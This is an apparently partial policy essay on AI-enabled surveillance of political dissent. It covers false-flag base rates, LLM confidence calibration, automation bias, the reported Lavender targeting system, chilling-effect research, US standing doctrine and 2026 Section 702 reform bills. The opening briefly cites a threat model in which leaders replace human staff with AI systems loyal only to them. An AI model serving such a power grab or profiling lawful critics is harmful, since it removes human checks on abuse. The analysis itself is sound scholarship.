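Governments need people to carry out surveillance, and those people can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, describes this as one of the ways security forces keep a government in check. If software does their work, that check weakens. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes an extreme case in which leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Surveillance of dissent would require much less than that, because AI would mainly need to take over reading and sorting messages, the work that used to require so many people.

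Staff have revealed much of what the public knows about these programmes. Former agents exposed the Army's domestic programme, and insiders supplied most of the detail about Israel's language models. A programme with fewer staff has fewer people who might expose it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person working on an improper programme has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it. Exposure is almost certain with 1,000 staff, but the chance falls to about 18 percent with 20, and lower still if superiors pick people who are unlikely to object.

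But large staffs have often failed to stop abuses. Hundreds of CIA employees knew about CHAOS, yet it ran for years. A small surveillance staff would also depend on other people, such as the engineers who maintain the system and the officers who make arrests.

Software could refuse some orders in place of human staff. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers set rules requiring AI systems to follow the law. A model built this way might refuse to draw up a list of protesters for arrest. The rule would help less where the law permits the analysis, and an agency that ran its own model could leave it out.

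### Looking for 500 plotters

AI analysis can harm innocent people by casting suspicion on them. It can also harm people by correctly identifying them as opponents of the government, which they have every right to be. More accurate software would reduce the first harm but could make the second worse.

False suspicion depends heavily on how rare the wanted people are. The share of flags that are correct is:

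share correct = (c × g) / (c × g + w × r)

Here g is the number of people in the group the agency is looking for, c is the share of them the software flags, r is the number of people outside the group, and w is the share of those people the software wrongly flags.

In a hypothetical case, an agency scans the messages of 50 million people to find 500 plotters. The software catches 95 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everyone else. It therefore flags 475 plotters and about 250,000 innocent people, or more than 500 innocent people for every plotter.

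These error rates would be very good for software that judges intentions from conversation. The result is poor because other people outnumber the plotters by 100,000 to 1, so software that wrongly flags even a tiny share of them flags a huge number of people.

An agency can avoid much of this problem by starting from a lead. Suppose it scans only the 1,000 people in contact with a known bomber, and five of them are plotters. At the same error rates, the software would flag about ten people, about half of them plotters. The calculation is therefore a much weaker argument against using the software in an investigation that already has a suspect than against scanning whole populations for plots.

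### Looking for five million critics

Now suppose the agency uses equally accurate software on the same 50 million people to look for the 5 million who criticise the government.

| | 500 plotters | 5 million critics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 475 | 4.75 million |
| False flags | About 250,000 | 225,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.2% | 95% |
| The same share with a hundredth of the false flags | 16% | 99.95% |

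With these error rates, a flag makes the odds that someone belongs to the group 190 times higher (95 divided by 0.5). The odds that a random person is a plotter are 1 to 100,000, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 500. The odds that a random person is a critic are 1 to 9, and a flag raises them to about 21 to 1.

Political opinions are probably easier to detect than plots for other reasons too. People who dislike a government tend to say so repeatedly, often openly to friends. Plotters try to hide what they are doing, and an agency has few past plots on which to test its software.

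More accurate software would help the motorist whose complaint about a parking fine was mistaken for a call to protest, but it would make Anna, who does plan to march, easier to find. She needs a limit on what the agency may look for or how it may use what it finds.

Accuracy in the published tests is well below that in the example. GPT-4o scored about 0.8 when Lee and colleagues used it to infer Reddit users' party from non-political posts. If software caught 80 percent of the 5 million critics and wrongly flagged 20 percent of everyone else, only 31 percent of its flags would be correct. A government that cared little about mistakes might still find such a list useful.

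An agency could improve the list by keeping only the flags that the model rated as high-confidence. When Lee and colleagues grouped GPT-4o's guesses about single texts by confidence rating, the least confident were little better than chance, and the most confident scored above 0.8.

### How much a model's confidence is worth

Other studies give less reason to trust the confidence that models report. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered test of 11 models, found that they reported 88 percent confidence on average but got 79 percent of answers right. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and often underconfident on easy ones. When predicting someone's age at death to within a year, the models reported a 34 percent chance of being right, but the true chance was about 10 percent.

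The same study gives some reason for optimism, because the models designed to reason step by step reported confidence very close to their actual accuracy across all versions of the lifespan task. However, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that newer models were not always better at judging their own accuracy, although two beat the human tester.

In a small study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Brianne Lee (2026) set a task closer to an intelligence analyst's. She gave six models three short answers about happiness, written by people aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked them to match each answer to its author. The 17-year-old had written the most formal one. Three models did about as well as random guessing but reported average confidence between 73 and 88 percent. Claude Fable 5 got 94 percent right but reported only 67 percent confidence. Lee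 chose texts that run against stereotype, and three texts are too few to show how often models make this mistake. But the results show that a model can be confident and wrong because someone writes in an unexpected style, which is a risk for anyone whose jokes sound like threats.

A model's confidence scores can be useful for ranking even when they are too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), a model estimated its chances of settling each of 100 open mathematical conjectures. It was highly overconfident, but it usually gave higher chances to the problems it went on to solve than to those it didn't. An agency could use a model's scores to decide whom to look at first, but it would be wrong to treat a score of 90 percent as a nine-in-ten chance that the person is guilty.

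### Whether people check the machine

Agencies usually answer worries about errors by promising that a person will review the results. This helps only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the software. Researchers use the term *automation bias* for people's tendency to trust automated advice too much.

The best military evidence is fairly reassuring. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave them advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and let them change their answers. They compared the cadets with 702 young members of the public from nine countries. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9 percent. Both groups ignored correct advice much more often, in about 45 percent of trials. But the cadets were students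 playing a short game, and the researchers had surveyed the public three years earlier.

Doctors have made less accurate diagnoses when given faulty AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings supposedly produced by AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the later ratings were right, but 45.5 percent when they were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations for the advice did not significantly help.

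Motivation and expertise seem to affect how well people catch an AI system's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct mistakes if doing so took extra effort. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weak or no automation bias in studies that gave experts tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that found strong automation bias used online workers with no stake in the answer. Intelligence analysts are experts doing their own work, so they may resist bad AI advice better than most people.

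Analysts' incentives could push them to accept the software's flags. According to Just Security, an analyst may be more afraid of being blamed for ignoring a flag that turns out to matter than for acting on a false one. Accuracy can also make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these careless errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An analyst whose software is right about critics 95 percent of the time may soon stop checking its results, and then nobody would notice that it had wrongly flagged the 225,000 people in the example.

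### Lavender's 10 percent

The best-known error rate for a military AI system is the 10 percent reported for Lavender, the Israeli army's program for listing suspected militants in Gaza. The figure comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and at its peak marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred targets by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved Lavender for general use.

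The staff therefore judged that 10 percent of the flagged people in that sample had been wrongly flagged. This figure does not measure the share of all Gazans whom Lavender wrongly marked or how many militants the program missed. Lavender could reach 90 percent partly because the people it was looking for were much more common than the plotters in the invented example. The 37,000 people it marked were about 1.6 percent of Gaza's population.

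The army disputes this account. It told +972 Magazine that its AI systems only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify each target. In a statement to the Guardian, quoted in Meyer's *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (2024), it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the two accounts partly agree, since in both the software brings together data for an analyst. They differ on how much checking follows.

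One officer told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

If 10 percent of the 37,000 were errors, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The true number could be higher, because the sample measured accuracy only at the time of the check. The same officer said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. An agency that rated people on their opposition to the government would also have to choose a cut-off, and lowering it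 would add people who had said nothing new.

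## Whether people who expect to be watched speak less

Surveillance may also silence people whom no agency ever targets. A *chilling effect* occurs when people refrain from lawful speech, reading or association because they expect to be watched. Suppose Anna, the invented student, reads that the NSA runs language models over foreign officials' email. She still asks Tomas about her thesis, but she doesn't mention the march. She has said less than she would have, although nobody has targeted or punished her and the story may not be true.

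Fear of punishment can also silence people. After US officers detained Rümeysa Öztürk, who had co-written an article criticising her university, other foreign students had a reason to keep quiet whether or not anyone read their messages. This fear is hard to separate from the fear of being watched, because people dislike being watched mostly because of what might follow.

To measure a chilling effect, researchers would have to compare what people said with what they would have said if they had not expected surveillance. Nobody can observe the latter, so researchers look for a moment when expectations suddenly changed, or remind some people of surveillance and not others. They also need to know whether people dropped a subject or just discussed it somewhere else. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) quotes the privacy scholar Daniel Solove's warning that people's own claims to have been chilled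 are weak evidence, since anyone could make them, and that better evidence will often be impossible to produce.

### Wikipedia after Snowden

Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013 provided a sudden change of this kind. Penney took 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. He then fitted this model:

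views = b0 + b1 × month + b2 × after + b3 × months since + error

Here b0 is the number of views at the start and b1 is the monthly trend before the leaks. "After" is 0 before the leaks and 1 afterwards, so b2 is the sudden change in June 2013, and b3 is any change in the trend from then on. A scare would make views drop, and they would recover later only if the scare was brief.

Monthly views dropped at once by 995,085, about a third of May's total. The article "Hamas" distorted the figures, because it usually had about 72,000 views a month but drew 1.2 million in July 2014, during a war in Gaza. Without it, the drop was 24 percent, and a gain of about 41,000 views a month turned into a loss of about 26,000.

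English Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15 percent of its views that June, which leaves roughly 10 percentage points of the drop unexplained. Penney therefore compared the 30 articles that people online had rated most sensitive with articles on less worrying subjects. The sensitive articles lost 26 percent of their views. Articles on infrastructure, such as "Bridge", lost 2 percent, and the most popular articles showed no significant change.

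Articles about security agencies are harder to use as a comparison. After Penney removed two with unusual spikes, the rest lost about 19 percent of their traffic. He writes that this drop was not statistically significant, but his table gives a p-value of 0.010, which means a drop that large would be unlikely if nothing had changed. When he corrected for the similarity in traffic from one month to the next, the drop shrank to 7 percent and was no longer significant, while the sensitive articles still lost 25 percent. The correction makes the result more credible, but it also shows that the size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

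The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 could also have exaggerated the drop. It probably led people to read articles about terrorism and homemade bombs just before the leaks, and that interest would have faded by summer anyway. The comparison articles would not reveal this, because few people would have read about bridges in response to the bombing. Penney also could not tell which countries the readers were in or whether they found the same information elsewhere.

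### Searches, surveys and a Facebook post

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) studied the same event using Google data from eleven countries on 282 search terms, which people had rated for sensitivity. The results changed between versions of the paper. One version found that searches for terms likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 10 percent, while Penney cites a 5 percent fall from the 2015 version. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, described a small but definite change in the United States and none elsewhere, and called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". The 2015 version of the paper reported an effect abroad too.

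This is only partly independent support for Penney. Both studies used the same government keyword list and the same month, so the Boston bombing could have affected both.

Surveys also suggest that a minority changed their habits. According to figures reposted by Strategic Study India (2016), 13 percent of people who knew about the Snowden stories said they avoided certain terms online, and 14 percent said they spoke more face to face. The second group had moved their conversations but had not necessarily given them up. Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* cites a survey of Muslim Americans, who had more reason than most to expect monitoring. Of those surveyed, 77.2 percent knew of no other Muslims who had changed their online habits. This counts against a very large effect, although people who censor themselves may not tell their friends.

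Communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants of government surveillance, showed them an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes in Iraq, and asked whether they would give their opinion. Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* explains that she built on the "spiral of silence", a theory that people are less likely to state political views publicly when they think most others disagree. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports 255 participants, while Social Science Space (2016) reports 224.

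The effect depended on what people thought of surveillance. Those who supported it became less willing to speak when they held a minority view and more willing when they agreed with the majority. People who merely tolerated surveillance reacted the same way, but less strongly. Those who opposed it did not. Surveillance may therefore push public discussion towards popular opinions without reducing the amount of it. However, the sample was small, and Stoycheff measured how people said they would respond to a public post, which may differ from what they would write to a friend.

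### Interviews in Uganda and Zimbabwe

Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023), in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe and found signs that surveillance discouraged free expression and public assembly. Stevens, Fussey and colleagues (2023), in *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’*, looked more closely at Zimbabwe, where people faced informers as well as digital monitoring. The effects varied widely in form and intensity, and included a loss of trust between people that made it harder for activists to organise.

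The interviews show a loss of trust that page views could not. But the interviews cannot show how common it is, because the researchers sought out people with experience of surveillance. These people also had good reason to fear arrest or violence, and that fear may have silenced them as much as surveillance did.

### How large the effect is, and how long it lasts

The 2013 evidence suggests that people likely read and searched less about sensitive subjects, probably by 5 to 20 percent. A 10 percent fall could mean that everyone read and searched slightly less or that one person in ten stopped completely. The second would matter more if those people were journalists or campaigners. The evidence that people speak less is weaker, and none of these studies measured what people wrote in private messages.

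The effect may have lasted more than a year, but this is less certain. Penney found a continuing decline only when he left out the "Hamas" article. Leaving it out was reasonable, since a war explains its traffic, but with it included he found no significant change in the trend. His data also end in August 2014, and other researchers he cites expect people to get used to surveillance and go back to their old habits.

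### When the reader is a machine

The Snowden stories were largely about automated surveillance. In 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and eight other organisations sued the NSA, alleging that it searched nearly all international text traffic for tens of thousands of terms, which no human staff could do. The drop in 2013 is therefore some evidence that people react to surveillance by machines as well as by humans.

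Language models could make the effect stronger. Avoiding a word such as "protest" would no longer be enough, so a cautious person would have to avoid the whole subject. A model could also read messages from people who used to assume that nobody had time to read them. But if this monitoring seems to have no consequences, people may get used to it, as they have to spam filters.

A warning about automated checks may also affect people in opposite ways. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) found that writers who had been warned about AI detection tended either to use AI more heavily or to stop using it. The experiment did not involve politics or the state, but it shows how an average could hide large changes in behaviour. In 2023, Murray and colleagues called the impact of AI-enabled surveillance uncertain. The other studies do not resolve that uncertainty, because people in them were not told that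 an AI system would read their private messages.

### Laird v. Tatum

Even a real chilling effect may not give someone *standing* to sue in a US federal court, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists challenged the Army's collection of files on civilian protest. They argued that the system discouraged free expression simply by existing, but did not complain of any specific action against them.

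The Supreme Court rejected the activists' case by five votes to four. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one. The Court had previously ruled for people who complained of chilling effects, but in those cases the government had used some power over them. Teachers, for example, had lost their jobs because of their political associations. Burger thought the activists wanted to use the courts to investigate Army intelligence themselves, and that continuous supervision of the executive branch was a job for Congress.

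The activists' lawyer had weakened their case by conceding that they were not "cowed and chilled" themselves. He said they represented millions of less courageous Americans. Almost any such lawsuit faces this difficulty, since people too frightened to attend a meeting are unlikely to sue the Army. Justice William O. Douglas argued in dissent that people should not have to lose a job or a reputation before they could sue. Making them wait, he wrote, would "immunize from judicial scrutiny all surveillance activities".

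### Clapper v. Amnesty International

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702. They said they regularly communicated with foreigners the government was likely to target. The U.S. Department of Justice replied in its brief that the injuries they feared were "conjectural and not imminent".

The Supreme Court agreed, again by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the government would have to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts, use Section 702 instead of another power, get the FISA Court's approval and succeed in collecting the messages. The plaintiffs' own messages would then have to be among those collected. The Court held that a future injury must be "certainly impending".

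The plaintiffs had also taken costly precautions to keep their conversations confidential. The majority answered that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, wrote that there was a "very high likelihood" that the government would intercept at least some of their communications. He pointed out that the Court had found standing in other cases where the injury was much less certain, according to UC Davis School of Law's *The First of Many Expected Five-Four Rulings at the Supreme Court*.

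Courts have good reasons to require a concrete injury. Without one, anybody who disliked an intelligence programme could ask a judge to supervise it. The majority in *Clapper* also worried that a terrorist could find out whether the government was watching him just by filing a lawsuit. The ruling did not prevent every challenge, because the government must notify criminal defendants when it uses Section 702 evidence against them. *Hasbajrami*, in which an appeals court held that queries need their own Fourth Amendment review, was a prosecution of this kind.

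That route helps only people whom the government prosecutes. Everyone else must prove that secret surveillance harmed them, but only the government knows whether it did. The legal scholar Neil Richards, quoted by Penney, calls this a "brutal paradox". If a model had ranked Anna 212th on a list of likely protest organisers, she could not learn that the list existed. Even if a newspaper revealed the programme, she would probably have to show that it included her messages.

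Penney hoped that data on page views would turn a subjective fear into objective evidence. The data could help an organisation such as the Wikimedia Foundation argue that surveillance drove away its readers. They would help an individual less, because a fall in traffic does not show who stopped reading. Burger's objection that the government had not ordered, forbidden or punished anything would also still apply.

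A federal judge dismissed the Wikimedia Foundation's lawsuit for lack of standing in 2015. An appeals court revived the foundation's claim two years later but ended the case in 2021 because a trial would have exposed state secrets. In Britain, people can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without first proving that an agency intercepted their messages. Amnesty International learned through the tribunal that GCHQ had intercepted its emails, two years after its American branch lost in *Clapper*.

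## Warrants for searches and limits on buying data

Congress can change surveillance rules without waiting for anyone to prove an injury in court. Lawmakers have made two main proposals. One would require officials to get a court order before reading Americans' messages that they find by searching data collected under Section 702. The other would stop officials from buying personal data, much of which they would need a warrant to demand. The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* contains both. Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren and Republican senators Mike Lee and Cynthia Lummis introduced it in March 2026, but it has not become law.

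### What Congress changed in 2024

Congress last renewed Section 702 in April 2024, for two years, through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. Before searching for a US person, an FBI employee must now justify the search in writing and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. ODNI also lists requirements for yearly training, penalties that increase with repeated mistakes, and notifying congressional leaders when a search term identifies a member of Congress. The FBI may no longer search solely for evidence of a crime, except to save lives or meet its legal duties in court cases.

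The 2024 law also expanded surveillance. It widened the range of companies that must help and required agencies to vet all foreigners travelling to the United States, according to a summary of the reform bill from the Office of Senator Lee (2026). Searching for a visitor can also return messages from Americans the visitor knows. The law did not require a judge to approve individual searches.

### What the search counts leave out

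Opponents of a warrant rule point out that the FBI now searches for far fewer US persons. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives 119,383 searches for 2022, 57,094 for 2023, 5,518 for 2024 and 7,413 for 2025. ODNI's annual report has the same figures for 2023 to 2025, though its years run from December to November. More than half of the drop came after the FBI had tightened its own rules but before the 2024 law.

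The number rose by 34 percent in 2025, which ODNI calls a slight increase. The Record reported that the FBI gave Congress the figure in a letter without explaining the rise.

These figures count unique search terms, not searches or people. If ten agents each look up the email address of Anna, the invented student, the FBI counts one. If one agent looks up her name, her phone number and two email addresses, it counts four. The FBI began removing duplicates with its figures for 2022, so the roughly 3.4 million searches reported for 2021 are not directly comparable with later figures.

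The FBI can also overcount searches about Americans. One of its tools runs searches in batches, and if one term in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50. It ran 3,486 searches this way in 2025, so some of the 7,413 searches counted may concern foreigners.

Other agencies count differently. NSA reports the number of terms its lawyers approved for searching message contents, even if nobody used them. It counts every search of metadata alone and reports those separately (8,328 in 2025). Adding those searches to the FBI's 7,413 and the 7,724 terms reported by the other three agencies gives 23,465, but that total has no clear meaning because it mixes searches with search terms.

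These figures exclude any search that doesn't name an American, no matter how many Americans' messages it returns. They also exclude unrecorded searches, such as those FBI agents made by choosing names from a list of a target's contacts.

### How a warrant rule would work

Under the reform bill, an FBI agent could still search the store for Anna's email address without asking a judge. The agent would need a foreign-intelligence purpose and would have to record the facts behind the search. The results could show whether the store held anything from her, along with metadata such as when she wrote to Tomas, the foreign official. The agent would normally need a warrant or a FISA order covering Anna to read the email itself. A judge would have to find probable cause, and her plan to attend a march would not provide it.

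Officials could read the email without an order in three situations:

- They reasonably believe that someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and there is no time to get authorization.
- Anna consents to that particular use.
- They need it to defend against a cyberattack and use it for nothing else.

They would have to report emergency and cybersecurity uses to the FISA Court and Congress within 14 days. A House bill, the *Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026*, has a similar warrant rule but limits the cybersecurity exception to searches for technical signs of an attack.

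The Senate bill would protect anyone in the United States, including the green-card holder's cousin while she was visiting from Toronto. It would apply the same rule to communications collected under Executive Order 12333. It would also give standing to sue to people who regularly exchange foreign-intelligence information with foreigners abroad and take reasonable steps to avoid surveillance, which would reverse much of *Clapper*.

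According to the fact sheet, between 28 and 38 percent of the FBI's searches for US persons in 2024 and 2025 returned Section 702 data. At that rate, about 2,100 to 2,800 of 7,413 search terms would return data. Agents would not need an order for each, because several terms can belong to one person and some cases would fall under an exception. Judges could still face far more applications than they do now, since ODNI counted only 606 targets in 2025 under the parts of FISA that require probable cause. The other three agencies would add their own applications.

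### The case against a warrant

The agencies' best argument is that they often have to search before they know whether they have evidence to show a judge. Suppose a captured terrorist recruiter's phone contains a Chicago number. Its owner could be a recruit, a cousin or an intended victim, and the FBI has no probable cause for any of these. A few messages the government already holds might settle the question in minutes, often in the owner's favour. ODNI also points out that a search collects no new data.

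A warrant rule is even harder to apply to searches about victims, who have usually done nothing to give a judge probable cause. The FBI estimates that in 2025 it used 786 search terms mainly to protect the person the search was about.

Opponents also say the present rules work. The fact sheet reports that 98.9 percent of reviewed searches for US persons complied with the rules, so requiring a judge's approval would delay about 90 proper searches for each improper one. PCLOB's staff found that paperwork was already discouraging FBI employees from making searches they could justify.

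The bill's exceptions address part of this problem. A company under attack by foreign hackers could consent to the search, or the FBI could use the cybersecurity exception. But asking for consent alerts the person. If a foreign spy is befriending an American scientist, the FBI may not want to warn the scientist before it knows whether the two are working together. The emergency exception would not apply either, because nobody's life is in danger.

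There is little evidence on whether requiring warrants would delay urgent searches. In 2025, the FBI never used an emergency exemption to skip a lawyer's approval for a batch search. This suggests that such urgent cases are uncommon, but it covers only one tool, and an in-house lawyer can answer sooner than a court.

Under the reform bill, investigators could use metadata to follow early leads. They could search Section 702 data without a court order to see whether a foreign target had replied to an American, a check that investigators failed to make before the Fort Hood shooting. They would need an order to read the reply. A judge might refuse to let agents read messages that later turned out to concern a real plot, and supporters of a warrant rule have to accept that risk.

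The compliance rate is a weaker argument because it measures how well staff follow rules that let them read Americans' messages without probable cause, and cannot show whether those rules are strict enough. The Brennan Center wants agencies to get either an ordinary warrant or a FISA order. For political dissent, the important difference is that a federal judge would decide, rather than a supervisor who works for the same FBI director as the agent asking to search a campaigner's messages.

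### What agencies could no longer buy

The reform bill's second part, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would ban federal law enforcement agencies from buying personal data about US persons or anyone in the United States. In an April speech to the Senate, published as *FISA* (2026), Wyden said FBI Director Kash Patel had confirmed that the Bureau buys Americans' location data.

The ban covers personal data in general, including some that the FBI could demand without a warrant. It also covers anonymous records that someone could link to a person by combining them with other data, so an agency could no longer argue, as it can under the 2024 framework for commercial data, that location records from 3,000 unnamed phones are harmless. Because the ban includes "derived data", the FBI could not buy a list of likely protesters that a broker had compiled with a language model.

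The bill makes several exceptions. Agencies could buy data that people had voluntarily made public if the sellers swore to this under penalty of perjury. This exception does not apply to location or biometric data, such as fingerprints. Other exceptions cover background checks done with consent, job applicants and rewards for whistleblowers. An agency could also buy a larger dataset if it had no reasonable way to remove data about the people the bill protects. It would then have to design every search to exclude them and destroy any information about them that a search returned.

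The purchase ban has no general exception for emergencies or cyberattacks. Officials could search for a particular person in data they already held if that person consented, or if the search was meant to protect that person's life or safety.

The ban on buying applies only to law enforcement, so it would not directly stop the NSA or the Defense Intelligence Agency, though they could not give the FBI data that it was forbidden to buy. According to the Office of Senator Lee, another part of the bill would generally bar intelligence agencies from acquiring datasets containing information about Americans, with exceptions for court orders, emergencies and consent. The agencies could also acquire a dataset covering both Americans and foreigners if they made every reasonable effort to remove the Americans' information before "operational use".

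The Pentagon says it fine-tunes AI systems on commercial data, and it is unclear from the sponsors' summary whether that counts as operational use. The rule might also not cover US Special Operations Command, which reportedly bought a prayer app's location data, because a military command is not obviously an "element of the intelligence community".

Officials can correctly object that a ban would stop the FBI from buying records that any advertiser could still buy. It would also deprive investigators of a quick source of leads, but they could still go to a judge when they had grounds to demand the same records.

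A purchase ban would do much less to limit the use of public posts. Agencies could collect these themselves, so the ban would not stop them from using AI to build political profiles from what people publish.

### Open questions and overnight labels

In the April speech, Wyden said he had asked several leading AI companies whether agencies could use their products to analyse information collected in bulk on Americans, and none had denied it. Their answers support his argument that "new tools require new rules", though they are not evidence that any agency uses their products this way. The Office of Representative Lofgren also argues that AI and data sales have outpaced legal protections. Whether a warrant rule would help depends largely on how Congress defines a query.

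The reform bill covers searches for an American's name or address, and also any query with "a significant purpose" of retrieving information about people the bill protects. It would therefore cover a question such as "Which students in Ohio are organising protests?", which a rule limited to names and addresses would miss. Officials could not normally read the messages that such a query returned, because the government could hardly get a warrant for people it had not identified.

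Suppose instead that an analyst is studying protests in Europe and asks who is organising them. The results might still include Anna's email to Tomas. The analyst could say that finding Americans was not a significant purpose of the question, and no court order would be needed. An inspector could check the recorded reason but might struggle to prove it false.

The March bill would close another gap by making a search count as a query even when it only covers results that software has already selected. An agent who picked Anna's name from a menu of Tomas's contacts would be making a query. Both this bill and a shorter one that Wyden introduced in June would require agencies to attribute automated searches, including a model's follow-up searches, to the employee who caused them.

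The warrant rule is harder to apply to labels that a model assigns before anyone searches. The March bill still defines a query as using "terms" to "retrieve" information. A model that labelled every stored email overnight would probably not be making a query, because it would have retrieved nothing for anyone. Officials would need an order to read Anna's email afterwards, but perhaps not to see that the model had ranked her 212th among likely protest organisers. The warrant rule protects "communications content" without specifying whether this includes a model's conclusions about that content, whereas the purchase ban expressly covers derived data.

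Wyden's June bill, *To implement reforms relating to foreign intelligence surveillance authorities* (2026), defines a query as "any technique, whether manual or automated, to detect or retrieve information". This definition doesn't require a search term, so it would probably cover the overnight labelling. If so, an agency would need a foreign-intelligence purpose before running the model, and listing people who oppose arms sales would not qualify.

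| What happens | Current law | March bill | June bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent searches for Anna's address | No court order needed | Order needed to read her email | Order needed to read her email |
| An agent asks which Americans are organising protests | No court order needed | Order needed to read the messages | Order needed to read the messages |
| An analyst asks about protests in Europe and finds Anna | No court order needed | Probably no order needed | Probably no order needed |
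| A model labels every email before anyone searches | Probably not a query | Probably not a query | Probably a query, so it needs a foreign-intelligence purpose |

The wider definition would also cover software that finds Americans' emails in order to delete them, because it detects information, even though it isn't used to look for foreign intelligence. The June bill protects oversight and training that other laws require, but that protection might not extend to this software. Congress could add an exemption for software that only translates, restricts or deletes messages. This would be much easier to apply than Restore the Fourth's proposal to count a query whenever a model takes in an American's message.

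### Renewal in 2026

The authority Congress renewed in 2024 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. According to *Wyden on FISA Surveillance* (2026), House leaders waited until about a week before the deadline to try to pass a renewal without reforms. Congress agreed only to short extensions, first to 30 April and then to 12 June. A late-April draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) restated the ban on targeting US persons and listed court orders that the government could already seek. Those provisions concerned targeting, so they would not have required a court order for a search.

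Lawmakers were also arguing over a FISA Court opinion of 17 March that is still secret. In a letter of 3 June, Wyden wrote that the opinion described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. The Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked the administration to publish it by 15 May, but the administration refused. Wyden put the details in a classified letter for other senators, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the problems were.

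Days before Section 702 was due to expire, Trump named Bill Pulte acting director of national intelligence. In a post republished in Techdirt's *702 reform*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation called Pulte unqualified and argued that his appointment showed why the law needed reform. On 10 June, Wyden offered a nine-month extension in exchange for the warrant rule in his shorter bill. A second bill would have extended Section 702 only to 18 September, with a stricter ban on targeting foreigners to get at Americans' messages. Congress passed neither, and the authority lapsed on 12 June.

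Collection continued because the FISA Court had approved a one-year certification in March, and the law lets it remain in force until it expires. The Brennan Center calculates that the certification lasts until 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Companies must keep handing over data until then. In November the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the CIA director urged Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would endanger people at home and troops abroad.

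Supporters of renewing Section 702 hoped to act before the new Congress met. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that Republican Senator Mike Rounds wanted to attach renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Democrats had just made gains in the midterm elections, and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of Section 702, warned that waiting until early 2027 would produce "a very different 702". *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Warner was also pressing for renewal before the new Congress met.

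On 12 November, more than 25 civil-society groups objected that adding the renewal of Section 702 to the defence bill at that stage would deny Congress a proper debate. They asked for a warrant rule and limits on buying data. As of 18 November, House and Senate negotiators had not decided whether to include Section 702 in the bill, and the account published on 4 December reported no later decision.

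## Internal rules and independent oversight

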